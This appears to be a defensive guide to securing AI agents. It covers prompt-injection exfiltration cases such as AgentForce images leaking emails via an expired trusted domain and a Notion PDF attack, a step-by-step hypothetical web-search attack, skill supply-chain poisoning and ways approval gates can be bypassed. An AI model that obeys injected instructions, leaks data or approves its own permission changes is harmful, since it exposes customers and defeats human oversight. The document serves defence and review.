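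Masking hides part of a value, for example by showing only the last four digits of a card number. If customers often ask which card they paid with, the data owner could later give the agent access to those four digits. The tool should mask the number before returning the record to the model. If the model receives the full number with an instruction to keep it secret, a prompt injection could still lead the model to reveal it. A masked record may still identify someone who made an unusual purchase and lives in a small town.

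Copies of the data can also remain after the agent's access ends. According to AWS, Amazon Quick can optionally log what users and the assistant write, and its memory can carry information from one session to another. If the support agent worked the same way, ending its access after 90 days would stop new reads but leave the old copies. The data owner therefore needs to set dates for both ending access and deleting the copies.

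The shop turns the agent's memory off and deletes its logs after 90 days. The logs contain the customer number and the names of the fields the agent read, but not their values. An auditor can still see whose data the agent used. OpenAI similarly recommends logging actions, approvals and results while minimising or redacting sensitive content. If another company hosts the model, the records also pass through its systems, so the data owner should check how long that company keeps them.

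The last question is where the agent's output can go. The shop allows replies only in the signed-in customer's chat window, with no emails, outside links or images. An image can leak data because a browser has to contact a server to display it, and the image's web address can contain the stolen data.

Sasi Levi and Noma Security demonstrated this with Salesforce's AgentForce, as Willison reported in September 2025. An attacker could put instructions in a web form for potential customers. When an employee later asked the agent about that entry, the agent added an image to its answer, and the image's URL contained other potential customers' email addresses. Salesforce allowed images only from trusted domains, but one of those domains had expired, so the researchers registered it and received the data. Salesforce has since fixed the problem.

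Restricting output to the company's own staff is not always enough either. Willison described a similar fault in Microsoft Copilot Cowork in May 2026. The agent could email the user's own inbox without approval, and opening a message containing an external image could send data to an attacker.

### When safe permissions become dangerous together

Two months later, the support manager asks for a web search tool so the agent can tell customers about courier delays. Combined with the agent's access to customer records, this tool could let an outsider steal customers' data, even though web search seems harmless on its own and the data owner has already approved access to the records.

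Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described the combination that makes this possible. An agent is vulnerable if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The underlying problem is that language models follow instructions in the text they read and can't reliably tell who wrote them. An attack on the support agent could work like this:

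1. An attacker publishes a page about courier delays that contains hidden instructions.
2. The agent finds the page while helping a customer.
3. Following the instructions, it looks up the customer's name, town and recent orders.
4. It puts those details into a request to the attacker's website, which records them.

The lookup tool and the search tool both work as intended, so testing each separately would find nothing wrong. The attack requires private data, untrusted content through which the attacker can reach the agent, and a way to send the data out. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the theft.

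Web search meets two of the three conditions. AWS lists it as both a source of outside content and a way for information to leave. Abi Raghuram used web search in a September 2025 attack on Notion's agent, which Willison also described. The attack hid instructions in a PDF for the agent to put a list of clients into a web address and pass that address to the search tool.

The limit of one customer per conversation would reduce the damage at the shop, because each attack could reveal only one customer's data. But a page that appeared in many searches could still collect many customers' details.

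Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea to actions as well as data theft. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state (alter data or settings) or communicate externally.

Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. If the task needs all three, the agent should work only with a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers find a dependable way to detect and refuse prompt injections.

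The migration agent has B and C, since it changes a production database. Meta discusses a similar agent that writes and runs code on internal systems, and keeps A out by filtering the agent's data according to who wrote it. The inputs entry in the migration request matters because, if the agent read support tickets, a customer could write instructions for it into one.

The database can be another source of untrusted text because it contains delivery notes that customers typed, and an error message might quote one. The migration program therefore returns only row counts and error codes.

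### Criticism and later revisions

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison pointed out the trifecta's main weakness, which is that it covers only data theft and an agent can do other kinds of damage. The security company Blue41 gives the example of an insurer's agent that reads claims and can pay them. An attacker submits a claim with hidden instructions to pay 4,800 euros into the attacker's account. The agent makes the payment without revealing any private data, so the trifecta doesn't apply. Meta's rule does cover this case if the payment system counts as sensitive, because the agent then has all three properties.

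Willison liked Meta's rule but objected to its original diagram, which labelled any two properties as "safe", including untrustworthy inputs together with the power to change state. He argued that this pair could cause harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system. An agent without B can therefore change only things that don't matter much, such as files in an isolated test area. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

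This reply resolves the objection only if people correctly identify which systems are sensitive. A team could call a product catalogue "not sensitive" because it contains no private data, and then let an agent that reads outside websites change the prices. Reviewers should ask what harm a change would do, as well as whether the data is secret.

A later version drops the third condition for write access. Andrew Bullen, head of AI security at the payments company Stripe, introduced the "lethal bifecta" in March 2026, according to ai-era's *Lethal Bifecta*. Under this test, an agent is dangerous if it reads untrusted content and can take a sensitive action. AWS uses nearly the same two conditions for Amazon Quick. The bifecta is the simplest test for production write access, because once a reviewer has classed an action as dangerous, they only have to check whether an outsider can influence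 the agent. The trifecta is still useful for data access, where data may leak through something as ordinary as an image.

None of these tests covers every danger. Blue41 also describes an agent that follows an attacker's instruction to repeat an expensive lookup until the service blocks the insurer's account. Blue41 recommends tracing every route from an agent's inputs to its actions. It sells software that monitors those routes, so it benefits if simple rules seem inadequate, but the trifecta does miss this attack. Limits on the number and cost of lookups would help.

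Meta acknowledges that its rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent with the full administrator access that the migration team originally requested would satisfy the rule if all its inputs were trustworthy, but it could still delete payroll by accident. The rule is therefore an additional check to apply after the reviewer has narrowed the access.

### Whether better defences make the rules unnecessary

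These combinations would be much less dangerous if models could reliably ignore prompt injections. In an August 2026 post, Anthropic reported that an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested three recent Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode on 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and that none of the 720 attempts succeeded. An Anthropic employee wrote that the post should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta".

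Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that auto mode could stop an attack in which a malicious software package's installation instructions looked like a normal part of the job. The test results also leave the true success rate uncertain. It could plausibly be as high as about 0.4% if the 720 attempts were independent. But there were only 72 scenarios, and if repeated attempts at a scenario nearly always have the same result, the rate could plausibly be as high as about 4%.

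Later that month, Willison discussed a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which auto mode allowed a command that started malware. In a few runs, Claude detected the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Both men concluded that agents at risk of attack should run in a sandbox with limited network access.

According to Willison's summary, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 earlier defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. A good result against a fixed set of attacks can therefore be misleading, because real attackers can change their approach.

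Filters that scan incoming text have a more basic problem, because whether an instruction is legitimate can depend on the situation. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard filter on 8,400 emails. The emails came in pairs that differed in one clause, which claimed authority in only one of the two. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two kinds apart, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

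*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a September review of the research, concludes that existing defences reduce the risk but don't solve the problem in general. Anthropic's newer result suggests the risk may now be much lower for some products. If a model is well tested, a reviewer could reasonably accept a small remaining risk, such as the exposure of one customer's delivery town, but testing would be a poor reason to give an agent that reads outside text access to a whole customer database, where one successful attack could expose 200,000 people.

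### When a task seems to need all three

Restricting these combinations makes agents less useful. *Escaping the Trifecta* (Duffield, 2026) describes an agent that fixes bugs in live software. Such bugs are hard to fix without production data, and those involving outside systems are hard to fix without searching the web. An agent with both kinds of access can fix more bugs, but it also comes close to meeting all three of Willison's conditions.

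The task often requires one of the conditions, so the reviewer has to look at the others. Lecture slides from UT Austin use the example of an agent that reviews code from strangers. That agent has to read untrusted content, so it should run without access to secrets or without a network connection. Willison considers outbound communication the easiest condition to restrict. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, released in June 2026, limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker.

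Meta also allows an agent to change its access partway through a session. The agent could start by searching the web without sensitive access, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. This could work for Duffield's agent if a person checked the proposed fix before it went live. The agent might still have read malicious instructions during its search, so the reviewer should not trust its conclusions.

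The shop's support agent might make hundreds of web searches a day, too many for an employee to check each one carefully before approving it. The reviewer finds that the agent only needs to know whether a parcel is late, so they refuse the web search tool and approve one that sends a tracking number to the shop's courier and returns one of five fixed statuses, such as "delayed". The tracking number comes from the order record, so the model can't replace it with other data. Because the statuses are fixed, the tool's replies can't contain an outsider's instructions.

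## Reviewing a new source of skills

The shop could approve the courier tool because the tool's replies could not contain an outsider's instructions. A skill from an outside publisher, however, consists mostly of instructions, and the agent loads it to follow them. The reviewer has to judge the instructions, any scripts that come with them, and whoever can change either later.

### What happens when an agent loads a skill

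Agent Skills is an open format that several coding agents use. Its *Specification* defines a skill as a folder containing at least a file called SKILL.md. The file starts with the skill's name and a description of what the skill does and when to use it, followed by the instructions. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates and data tables.

Agents load a skill in stages. At start-up, the harness adds the name and description of every installed skill to the model's input, at about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). If a task seems to match a description, the agent loads the rest of SKILL.md. It opens the skill's other files only when it needs them. Even an unused skill therefore adds its description to every session. A reviewer who reads only SKILL.md may miss files that the agent will load later.

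Suppose the shop's analytics team installs a skill for writing the monthly sales report. When an employee asks for the report, the agent loads the skill's instructions, which tell it to run a script on the sales figures. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a script runs on the user's machine with the user's privileges, so it can read any file the user can, including files the report doesn't need.

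SKILL.md can also list "allowed tools". The specification describes these as tools pre-approved to run, so a reviewer should treat the list as a request for permission rather than a limit. The field is experimental, and products differ in how they support it.

### Approving a source, a publisher or a version

| What the reviewer approves | What agents may load | What can change without another review | Where it makes sense |
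|---|---|---|---|
| One version | The exact files the reviewer examined | Only things outside those files, such as a package that a script downloads | Skills from outside publishers |
| A publisher | Every skill and update from that publisher | The contents, the number of skills, and who controls the account | An in-house team whose releases already get a separate review |
| A source | Everything available there | All of the above, and who may publish | A registry that the organisation runs and fills only with approved versions |

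Approving a public registry means trusting thousands of strangers. ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent, had skills from 17,130 authors in March 2026, according to Li and colleagues. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there before attackers planted hundreds of malicious skills early that year. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) estimates that ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in 91 days that spring. An organisation that approved the whole registry in March would have been trusting nearly 32,000 more listings by June, each able to use whatever access the organisation's agents already had.

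Approving a single publisher is safer, but it still means trusting whoever controls the account in future. Some registries only link to files on GitHub. If the owner of a linked repository renames their account, someone else may be able to take the old name and put different files at the same address. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 121 skills that depended on seven repositories that could be taken over this way. The most popular had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the account names to keep attackers out. Even if a reviewer had read every line of those skills and found nothing wrong, the next download could have contained an attacker's files.

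### How many public skills are vulnerable or malicious

A vulnerable skill has a weakness that could lead to harm even if its author meant well. A malicious skill is one whose author intended harm. A reviewer can ask an honest author to fix a weakness, but should refuse everything from a dishonest author.

Four large studies measured different parts of this problem. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers many kinds of vulnerability, while *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers deliberate abuse. Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether scanner results overstate the danger, and Li and colleagues counted mistakes made by honest skill authors.

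| Study | Skills examined | Method | Vulnerable | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 from two registries, December 2025 | Fixed rules and language models | 26.1% | Not measured; 5.2% had high-severity patterns |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 from the same two registries, January 2026 | Automated screening, then test runs and manual review | Not measured across the registries | 157 skills (0.16%) |
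| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180 from three registries and GitHub | Scanners, then a comparison of flagged skills with their repositories | Not measured | 15 of 2,887 flagged cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious |
| Li and colleagues | 48,682 from ClawHub, March 2026 | Automated screening, then manual review | 315 skills (0.65%) with a confirmed flaw in the author's own code | Not studied |

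The 26.1% and the 0.65% differ so much mainly because of their definitions. Liu, Wang and colleagues' 26.1% includes skills that request more permission than they need or don't specify the exact version of an outside package. Their method also can't reliably distinguish carelessness from malice, so the 5.2% is not a count of malicious skills. They checked the method on 200 hand-labelled skills. It found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills, and 86.7% of the skills it flagged were vulnerable. These errors nearly cancel out, so the corrected share is about 27% (26.1% × 0.867 ÷ 0.825). The researchers put the true figure between 23% and 30%.

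Li and colleagues counted a flaw in an author's code only if text supplied by the agent could reach a command that would execute that text. They reviewed every case their tool flagged, but the tool covered only Python and JavaScript, so it may have missed flaws in other languages. Two reviewers agreed less on these flaws than on other kinds (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

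The researchers also found that 49.6% of the skills whose outside packages they could check used a version with a publicly known flaw, but the agent's input could reach the flawed function in only 3.0% of the affected skills. In a sandbox, they successfully exploited 21 of the 22 flaws they tried in skill authors' own code. A reviewer with limited time should check the skill author's own scripts before working through a long list of package warnings.

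The 0.16% figure for malicious skills could be too low or too high. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran each of 4,287 suspicious skills for at most 60 seconds, and never ran the skills that passed the first screening. When they rechecked 413 of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed as malicious, 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which suggests about 80 more in all. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the test, so their purpose remains unclear.

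However, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, re-examined the 157 skills and confirmed only 95 as malicious, which lowers the share to about 0.10%. They judged 34 benign and the rest risky or unclear. Confirmed malicious skills therefore seem rare, at around one or two in a thousand, though the true rate could be higher because of the dormant triggers.

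The 0.52% from Holzbauer and colleagues is a share of the skills that two scanners had already flagged, so it can't be compared with the 0.16%. It also excludes ClawHub, whose skills had no GitHub repository to compare them with. An attacker could also build a repository that makes a harmful skill look legitimate.

Security companies reported much higher figures for ClawHub. According to *ASTELD*, Koi Security counted 341 malicious skills among 2,857 (12%), and later reports raised the number to 1,184. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's figure of more than 800, or roughly 20% of the registry. That percentage implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, but Holzbauer and colleagues put ClawHub at 18,412 on March 9. At that size, 800 skills would be about 4%.

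Copies can also inflate counts of malicious skills. Yang and colleagues started with a research collection of 703 malicious skills from public registries, found only 193 distinct ones, and confirmed 148 of those. The ClawHub attack still shows that one registry can temporarily be far more dangerous than average.

### What automated scanning misses

Many registries scan skills and show users the result. Holzbauer and colleagues compared the scanners on two registries and found that the share of skills flagged ranged from 3.8% to 41.9%. Of the 27,111 skills that five scanners had all checked, at least one scanner flagged 8,402, but all five flagged only 33.

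Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's three scanners with the judgement of two human reviewers, who labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner found 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed review, and the worst found 22%. The reviewers would also have flagged about 24% of the skills that every scanner passed. These estimates apply to a pool of 276 skills rather than the whole registry, and "needs review" is a much lower bar than "malicious". ClawHub's overall verdict is also automated, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), so it can't be used to settle such disagreements.

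Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. The best scanner overall missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly blocked 6.3% of the benign ones. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner blocked no benign skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones.

Even the best of these scanners would produce mostly false alarms on a public registry, because so few skills are malicious. If 0.16% of skills were malicious, a registry of 100,000 would contain 160 malicious ones. The scanner would catch about 149 of them and flag about 6,290 harmless skills, so only one in 43 flagged skills would be malicious. The real number of false alarms depends on how closely the registry resembles the test set.

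A reviewer should read the scanners' individual findings, even when the overall verdict is "safe". Many misses occurred when a scanner identified the harmful behaviour but then rated its severity too low or dismissed it. Many false alarms came from sensitive operations that the skill needed for its job. For example, one scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that had issued the key.

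### Reviewing one skill

The reviewer of the sales-report skill starts with its publisher, finding out who controls the repository and checking that the copy on offer comes from there and not from a lookalike. Popularity is poor evidence that a skill is trustworthy, because a star doesn't show that anyone has read the skill, and Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of ClawHub listings had neither a star nor a comment.

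The reviewer then reads the instructions and reference files as carefully as the code. In the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues studied, 84.2% of the harmful elements were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in code files. The reviewer should open the files as plain text, because a formatted web page can hide part of what the model will receive.

The reviewer next lists everything the skill uses, including files, credentials, tools, web addresses and outside packages. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) separates a skill's intent from the access it exposes, and the reviewer needs to consider both. A sales-report skill with no malicious intent may still be a poor choice for an agent that also holds the credential for live orders. The team could run it in a separate agent that can read only the sales figures.

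The reviewer also runs the skill on an isolated machine with invented data and fake credentials, and records the files it changes and the connections it attempts. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran each suspicious skill three to five times with different inputs. A run may reveal behaviour the reviewer missed in the text, but an uneventful run is weak evidence of safety because some behaviour appears only under particular conditions.

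If the skill passes, the reviewer records its cryptographic digest, a short code that software calculates from the files and that changes if even one character changes. A version number is less reliable because a publisher can reuse the number for different files. The digest has to cover the whole folder, including the reference files. A matching digest shows that the files are the ones the reviewer approved, but not that they are safe, and it doesn't cover anything a script downloads while running. The approved copy should therefore include its outside packages at fixed versions, and the reviewer should refuse a skill that needs to download new code each time it runs.

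Finally, an administrator copies the approved files to an internal registry, and the agents load the skill only from there. The team can then keep using the skill if the original disappears. Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 skills that registries still listed but that were no longer in their repositories.

An internal copy doesn't receive security fixes automatically, so someone has to watch for them. Automatic updates alone wouldn't be enough, because many authors don't fix their packages. Li and colleagues found that 78.3% of the ClawHub skills that used a package with a known flaw were published after the flaw became public.

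### Updates that reopen the review

Every change to a skill's files produces a new digest, so an agent that accepts only approved digests will not load the update until someone approves it. The reviewer can compare the old and new files instead of starting again. The update needs another independent review if it does any of the following:

- adds or changes a script or an outside package
- uses a new credential, file location or web address
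- pre-approves more tools
- changes what the instructions tell the agent to do
- changes the description, which affects when the agent uses the skill
- comes from a new owner.

A colleague can approve a corrected spelling or a clearer heading after comparing the old and new versions. The publisher's release notes are not enough to establish that an update is this minor, since they may leave out the change that matters.

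The shop should review a skill again, even if its files haven't changed, when an agent that loads it gains new permissions, when someone discovers a flaw in one of its packages, or when a registry removes it. For example, if the analytics agent gains the power to pay refunds, every skill it loads can influence refunds too. If a registry removes a skill, the shop should stop its agents from loading it before it investigates.

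### Sixty skills or three

Suppose the analytics team asks to trust a public repository of 60 skills, all from one publisher. The team needs only three, for writing the sales report, cleaning spreadsheets and drawing charts. Liu, Wang and colleagues spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill they labelled by hand. The comparison below uses that range and assumes another 30 minutes per skill for the isolated run and the records. It also assumes the publisher updates each skill once a month and checking an update takes ten minutes.

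| | Trust the repository | Approve three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Time to review every skill at the start | 45 to 60 hours | 2¼ to 3 hours |
| Expected number of vulnerable skills, at 26.1% | About 16 | About 1 |
| Descriptions added to each session | About 6,000 tokens | About 300 tokens |
| Updates in a year | 720 | 36 |
| Time to check those updates | 120 hours, or none if they install automatically | 6 hours |
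| New skills from the publisher | Available to the agent at once | Unavailable until someone approves them |

Few reviewers would spend a week and then another 120 hours a year on skills that nobody had asked to use. They would more likely skim a few and let the updates install automatically. The agent would then receive 720 unreviewed updates a year, and one bad update would be enough to cause harm.

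Choosing three skills from this publisher instead of 60 may not help much if the publisher is dishonest. If each skill were an independent draw with a 0.16% chance of being malicious, the chance of at least one malicious skill would be about 9% among 60 skills and 0.5% among three. But skills from one publisher are not independent. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute 54.1% of the malicious skills they found to a single actor.

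Fixing the versions also protects the shop if an attacker takes over an honest publisher's account six months later. Agents that update automatically will receive the attacker's files, but agents with fixed versions will keep using the old files until a reviewer accepts a new version.

A fair objection to the narrower approval is that the team will have to wait if it later needs a fourth skill. The review should take about an hour, so a promise to answer within a day or two would remove most of the inconvenience. If the team needed 40 of the 60 skills, reviewing the whole repository might be reasonable, but the shop should still pin each skill to a specific version.

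### What administrators can restrict

Some agent products distribute skills inside plugins, which users install from marketplaces. In June, GitHub (2026) announced a public preview of a setting that lets a business list the marketplaces its staff may use. GitHub's Copilot then blocks users from installing plugins from anywhere else, both in its command-line version and in the code editor VS Code.

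Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a setting with the same name, `strictKnownMarketplaces`. The security vendor PromptArmor reports in *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, its summary of such settings, that leaving this one undefined allows every marketplace and setting it to an empty list blocks them all. Claude Code applies the restriction to updates as well as installations, so a marketplace a user added before the policy began can no longer supply plugins.

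According to Anthropic's *server managed settings*, only Owners and Primary Owners can change the settings that Claude Code receives from Anthropic's servers. This keeps ordinary users from approving their own sources. An Owner could still add a new marketplace alone, so the organisation needs its own rule that someone else must approve the change.

With a marketplace list alone, an organisation approves sources, not versions. It can control both by listing only its internal marketplace and filling it with approved versions. It can also restrict an outside plugin to one version. For example, the software company Atlan's *managed installation* instructions for Claude Code tell administrators to enter the approved release identically in two settings. An administrator who enters it in only one has misconfigured the restriction, but could easily believe it works.

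Before relying on any of these settings, an administrator should try to get around them from an ordinary employee's account. A skill is only a folder of files, so the test should include copying an unapproved one by hand into a place where the agent looks for skills.

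## Enforcing the approval in software

An approval takes effect only when software turns it into a permission the agent can use. Before then, the person who requested the change may have several chances to alter what the reviewer approved or to bypass the review.

### From an approved request to a live permission

The owner of the online shop's database server approved four narrow operations for the migration agent. The agent carries them out through the migration program. Suppose the shop keeps the list of permitted operations in a file on GitHub. An engineer edits a copy of the file and opens a pull request, the server owner approves it, and the engineer merges it into the main branch, which holds the official version. An automated deployment job then copies the file to the server that runs the migration program, after which the agent can use the new operations.

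One engineer could regain control at any of these steps:

| Step | How one engineer could regain control | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Tell a coding agent to open the pull request, then approve it as its reviewer | Treat whoever instructed the agent as the requester |
| Review | Add a delete operation after the server owner has approved the file | Cancel the approval when the file changes |
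| Merge | Use administrator rights to merge without a review | Apply the rule to administrators, and choose them from outside the team |
| Deployment | Deploy another branch that contains an unreviewed file | Deploy only from the protected branch, after someone else agrees |
| Live use | Edit the file directly on the server | Let only the deployment job write to the server |
| Record | Delete the log entry | Keep the log in an account the team can't change |

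A single gap is enough to bypass the approval process. For example, an engineer who can edit the live file doesn't need anyone's approval, however carefully the server owner reads pull requests. They might also edit it to fix an urgent fault and forget to change it back. An agent that runs under the engineer's account can bypass approval in the same way.

### Properties of a sound approval

An approval system needs seven properties to close these gaps:

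1. The agent can't write to the place that holds its permissions. Otherwise it could add a delete operation to its own list.
2. Nobody can approve their own request, including one they made through an agent or a second account.
3. An approval covers only the exact content the reviewer saw. Software can enforce this with a digest, as it does for an approved version of a skill.
4. Each approval works once. Approval to run migration 214 today shouldn't let the agent run it again next week, when the data may have changed. Approval of standing access can still cover many actions, but it should create only one grant.
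5. Approvals and permissions both expire. An approval that nobody used in March shouldn't start working in September.
6. The software refuses by default, for example when no reviewer answers or when it can't read its own rules.
7. The requester can't alter the log.

### How much these properties helped in tests

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026), an independent researcher, measured several of these properties. He or she built a system in which a planner drafts an action, a gate applies fixed rules to it, an executor carries it out and an auditor reviews the log. The gate can allow an action, refuse it or refer it to a person. The 313 test cases included ordinary work, dangerous actions, attempts to get around the gate, tampering after approval and deliberately broken components.

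One early version blocked only 77.8% of an agent's attempts to reuse an old approval. Making each approval single-use raised this to 100%. Another version checked the description of an approved action but not the file that would run. In 31 attacks on approvals, such as changes made after approval, the share blocked rose from 61.3% to 90.3% when the executor also checked the file just before running it. In a separate test with real files, two of seven altered actions deleted a decoy file before this fix, and none did afterwards.

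Much of the protection came from the operating-system sandbox, which limits the files a program can change regardless of the gate's decision. Of 117 workable attempts to get around the gate, 115 succeeded with no protection, 36 against the full approval system, and nine once Jing added the sandbox. An organisation that copied the approval rules without the sandbox would therefore have let through four times as many attempts as one that used both.

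The complete system also refused six of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%), though with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. The gate refused none of them. The sandbox refused them because it allowed writing in fewer places than the gate did, so making the two lists of writable locations match might prevent some of these refusals. The system also did not always refuse by default, doing so in only 87.5% of the tests with broken components.

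These results come from a preprint by one author, who wrote the tests and ran them on one Windows machine. The sandbox figures come mostly from a simulation. When Jing ran 94 of the commands for real, 66 gave a usable result, and five of those (7.6%) took effect. That is close to the simulated rate of 7.7%, but they weren't the five commands the simulation had predicted. The overall rate is therefore more trustworthy than the prediction for any particular command.

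Jing's headline figures also assume that the agent approves its own request whenever the gate asks for approval. A real reviewer who refused some of those requests would have improved the results. The same assumption affects Jing's comparison with three language models that had only a written instruction to seek approval. The models "permitted" 78.1% of dangerous operations, but that figure includes cases where a model correctly asked for approval, so it is better evidence against self-approval than evidence that models ignore instructions.

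Jing found four defects in the system, all by running tests rather than by reviewing the design. One of them wrongly refused valid requests, which made the system look safer than it was. An organisation should likewise test its own approval system by trying to reuse an approval and editing a file after approval.

### Protected branches on GitHub

The shop can get several of the seven properties from existing GitHub settings. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains how an administrator can block changes to a branch unless they arrive in a pull request with enough approvals. By default, anyone with write access can approve a change, including a teammate who knows little about the database. The shop should therefore name the server owner as the "code owner" of the permissions file and require a code owner's approval.

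GitHub records the exact set of changes at the time of approval, and administrators can have it cancel the approval if that set later changes. OpenSSF, an open-source security group, recommends this option in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* because a developer could otherwise add different code after the review. A looser option keeps old approvals and only requires approval of the latest version from someone other than the person who last added changes. GitHub says cancelling old approvals is safer for anyone worried about unapproved content.

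Write access could weaken the shop's review in two further ways. If a reviewer asks for changes and then becomes unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection, unless the administrator has limited who may do so. Anyone with write access can also report that an automated test has passed. An agent with that access could report that its own work passed, so the administrator should accept test results only from the app that runs the tests.

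The largest gap is that these rules don't apply to repository administrators by default. A separate setting extends the rules to them, which prevents accidents, but administrators also control that setting.

### When a coding agent writes the change

Suppose the engineer asks Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, to edit the permissions file. Copilot is then the author of the pull request, so a simple ban on approving your own work would let the engineer approve it. On GitHub, the engineer can still click "approve", but that approval doesn't count towards the required number, so someone else has to approve the change. This rule has an effect only if the repository requires approvals.

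Oracle applies the same principle to access requests. According to its *Advanced Access Requests Can't Be Approved by the Requester*, people can't approve requests they submit, even when they submit them for someone else. An engineer who requests access for an agent is in the same position.

A newer feature could again allow changes to be merged without independent review. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on September 1 that Copilot's approval can count toward the number a repository requires. The feature is in public preview and off by default. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. In a repository that requires one approval, Copilot might then both write and approve a change, leaving the engineer who assigned the task as the only person involved. The September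 announcement makes no exception for Copilot's own pull requests, so administrators should test this combination before relying on it. They can also choose which files Copilot may approve, and should exclude any that set permissions.

A credential can be at risk even before the review finishes. GitHub can run automated jobs, called workflows, on a proposed change, and some workflows have access to passwords and keys. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, workflows don't run on Copilot's changes by default until a person allows it. That person may be the engineer who assigned the work, so this step isn't an independent review. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets repository administrators remove the step to get test results faster.

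### Approving the deployment

After the merge, the deployment job needs a credential for the migration program's server. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes how the shop can withhold that credential until a reviewer approves the job. This is stronger than a rule that only delays the job, because the job can't reach the server without the credential. The shop can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, but only one has to approve. If all six belong to the engineering team, the server owner may never see the deployment.

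Until October 2023, a listed reviewer on GitHub could both start a deployment and approve it. GitHub's *Actions* (2023) introduced an option to prevent this, but someone still has to turn it on. By default, administrators can also bypass the review, though a team can disallow this.

The shop should allow deployments only from protected branches, but even with this setting, GitHub allows every branch to deploy if the repository has no branch rules. An administrator who deleted the shop's only branch rule would therefore remove both the review of the file and the limit on which branches can deploy.

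### Approving a cloud role

Some permissions are roles in a cloud account instead of entries in a file. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes a service that grants a role for a limited time. An administrator first writes an "entitlement", which states who may request the role, how long it can last and who, if anyone, has to approve it. People can't approve their own requests. A request for immediate access expires if nobody answers within 24 hours, according to Google Cloud's *Approve or deny grants with Privileged Access Manager*.

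Entra, Microsoft's identity service, also bans self-approval for administrator roles and gives approvers 24 hours to respond, a limit customers can't change. With either product, an unanswered request expires without granting access. If the shop's team makes a request on Friday evening and nobody responds over the weekend, the team will have to ask again on Monday.

Google Cloud lets administrators allow software accounts and AI agents as approvers, while Microsoft doesn't let service principals approve requests. Google Cloud also has a preview feature that can require up to two rounds of approval, with up to five approvals in each, so the shop could require both the system owner and the data owner to agree. In Microsoft's workflow, the first approver to respond decides the request.

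Automatic removal isn't always immediate, because access changes take time to spread through Google's systems. Google Cloud also warns that the service may not work as expected if someone edits its temporary roles by hand or with another program. The shop should check that the role is gone rather than assume it ended on time.

### Access to model weights

AI laboratories use similar approvals to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards, and the company can't take the copy back. Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among its controls when it tightened its security in May 2025. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that access to research storage containing model weights required approval from more than one party and expired unless someone renewed it.

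Because these systems are internal, outsiders can't look up which administrator could switch the rule off, whereas they can for GitHub or Google Cloud. If an agent asks for the weights, two-party authorisation raises the same question as a Copilot pull request, which is whether the person directing the agent can also approve its request. That person shouldn't count as the second party.

### Who can switch each control off

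| Control | Default | Who can remove or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Required approval on a GitHub branch | Off; once on, it exempts administrators | Repository administrator, or a custom role that can edit repository rules |
| Cancelling an approval when the content changes | Off | The same people |
| Not counting your approval of a pull request you asked Copilot to write | On, if the repository requires approvals | Repository administrator, by removing that requirement |
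| Not counting Copilot's own approvals | On | Repository administrator, unless the organisation or enterprise has fixed the setting |
| Ban on approving a deployment you started | Off | Environment administrator |
| Approval of a Google Cloud role | Chosen for each entitlement | Privileged Access Manager administrator |
| Approval of a Microsoft Entra role | Chosen for each role | Privileged Role Administrator |

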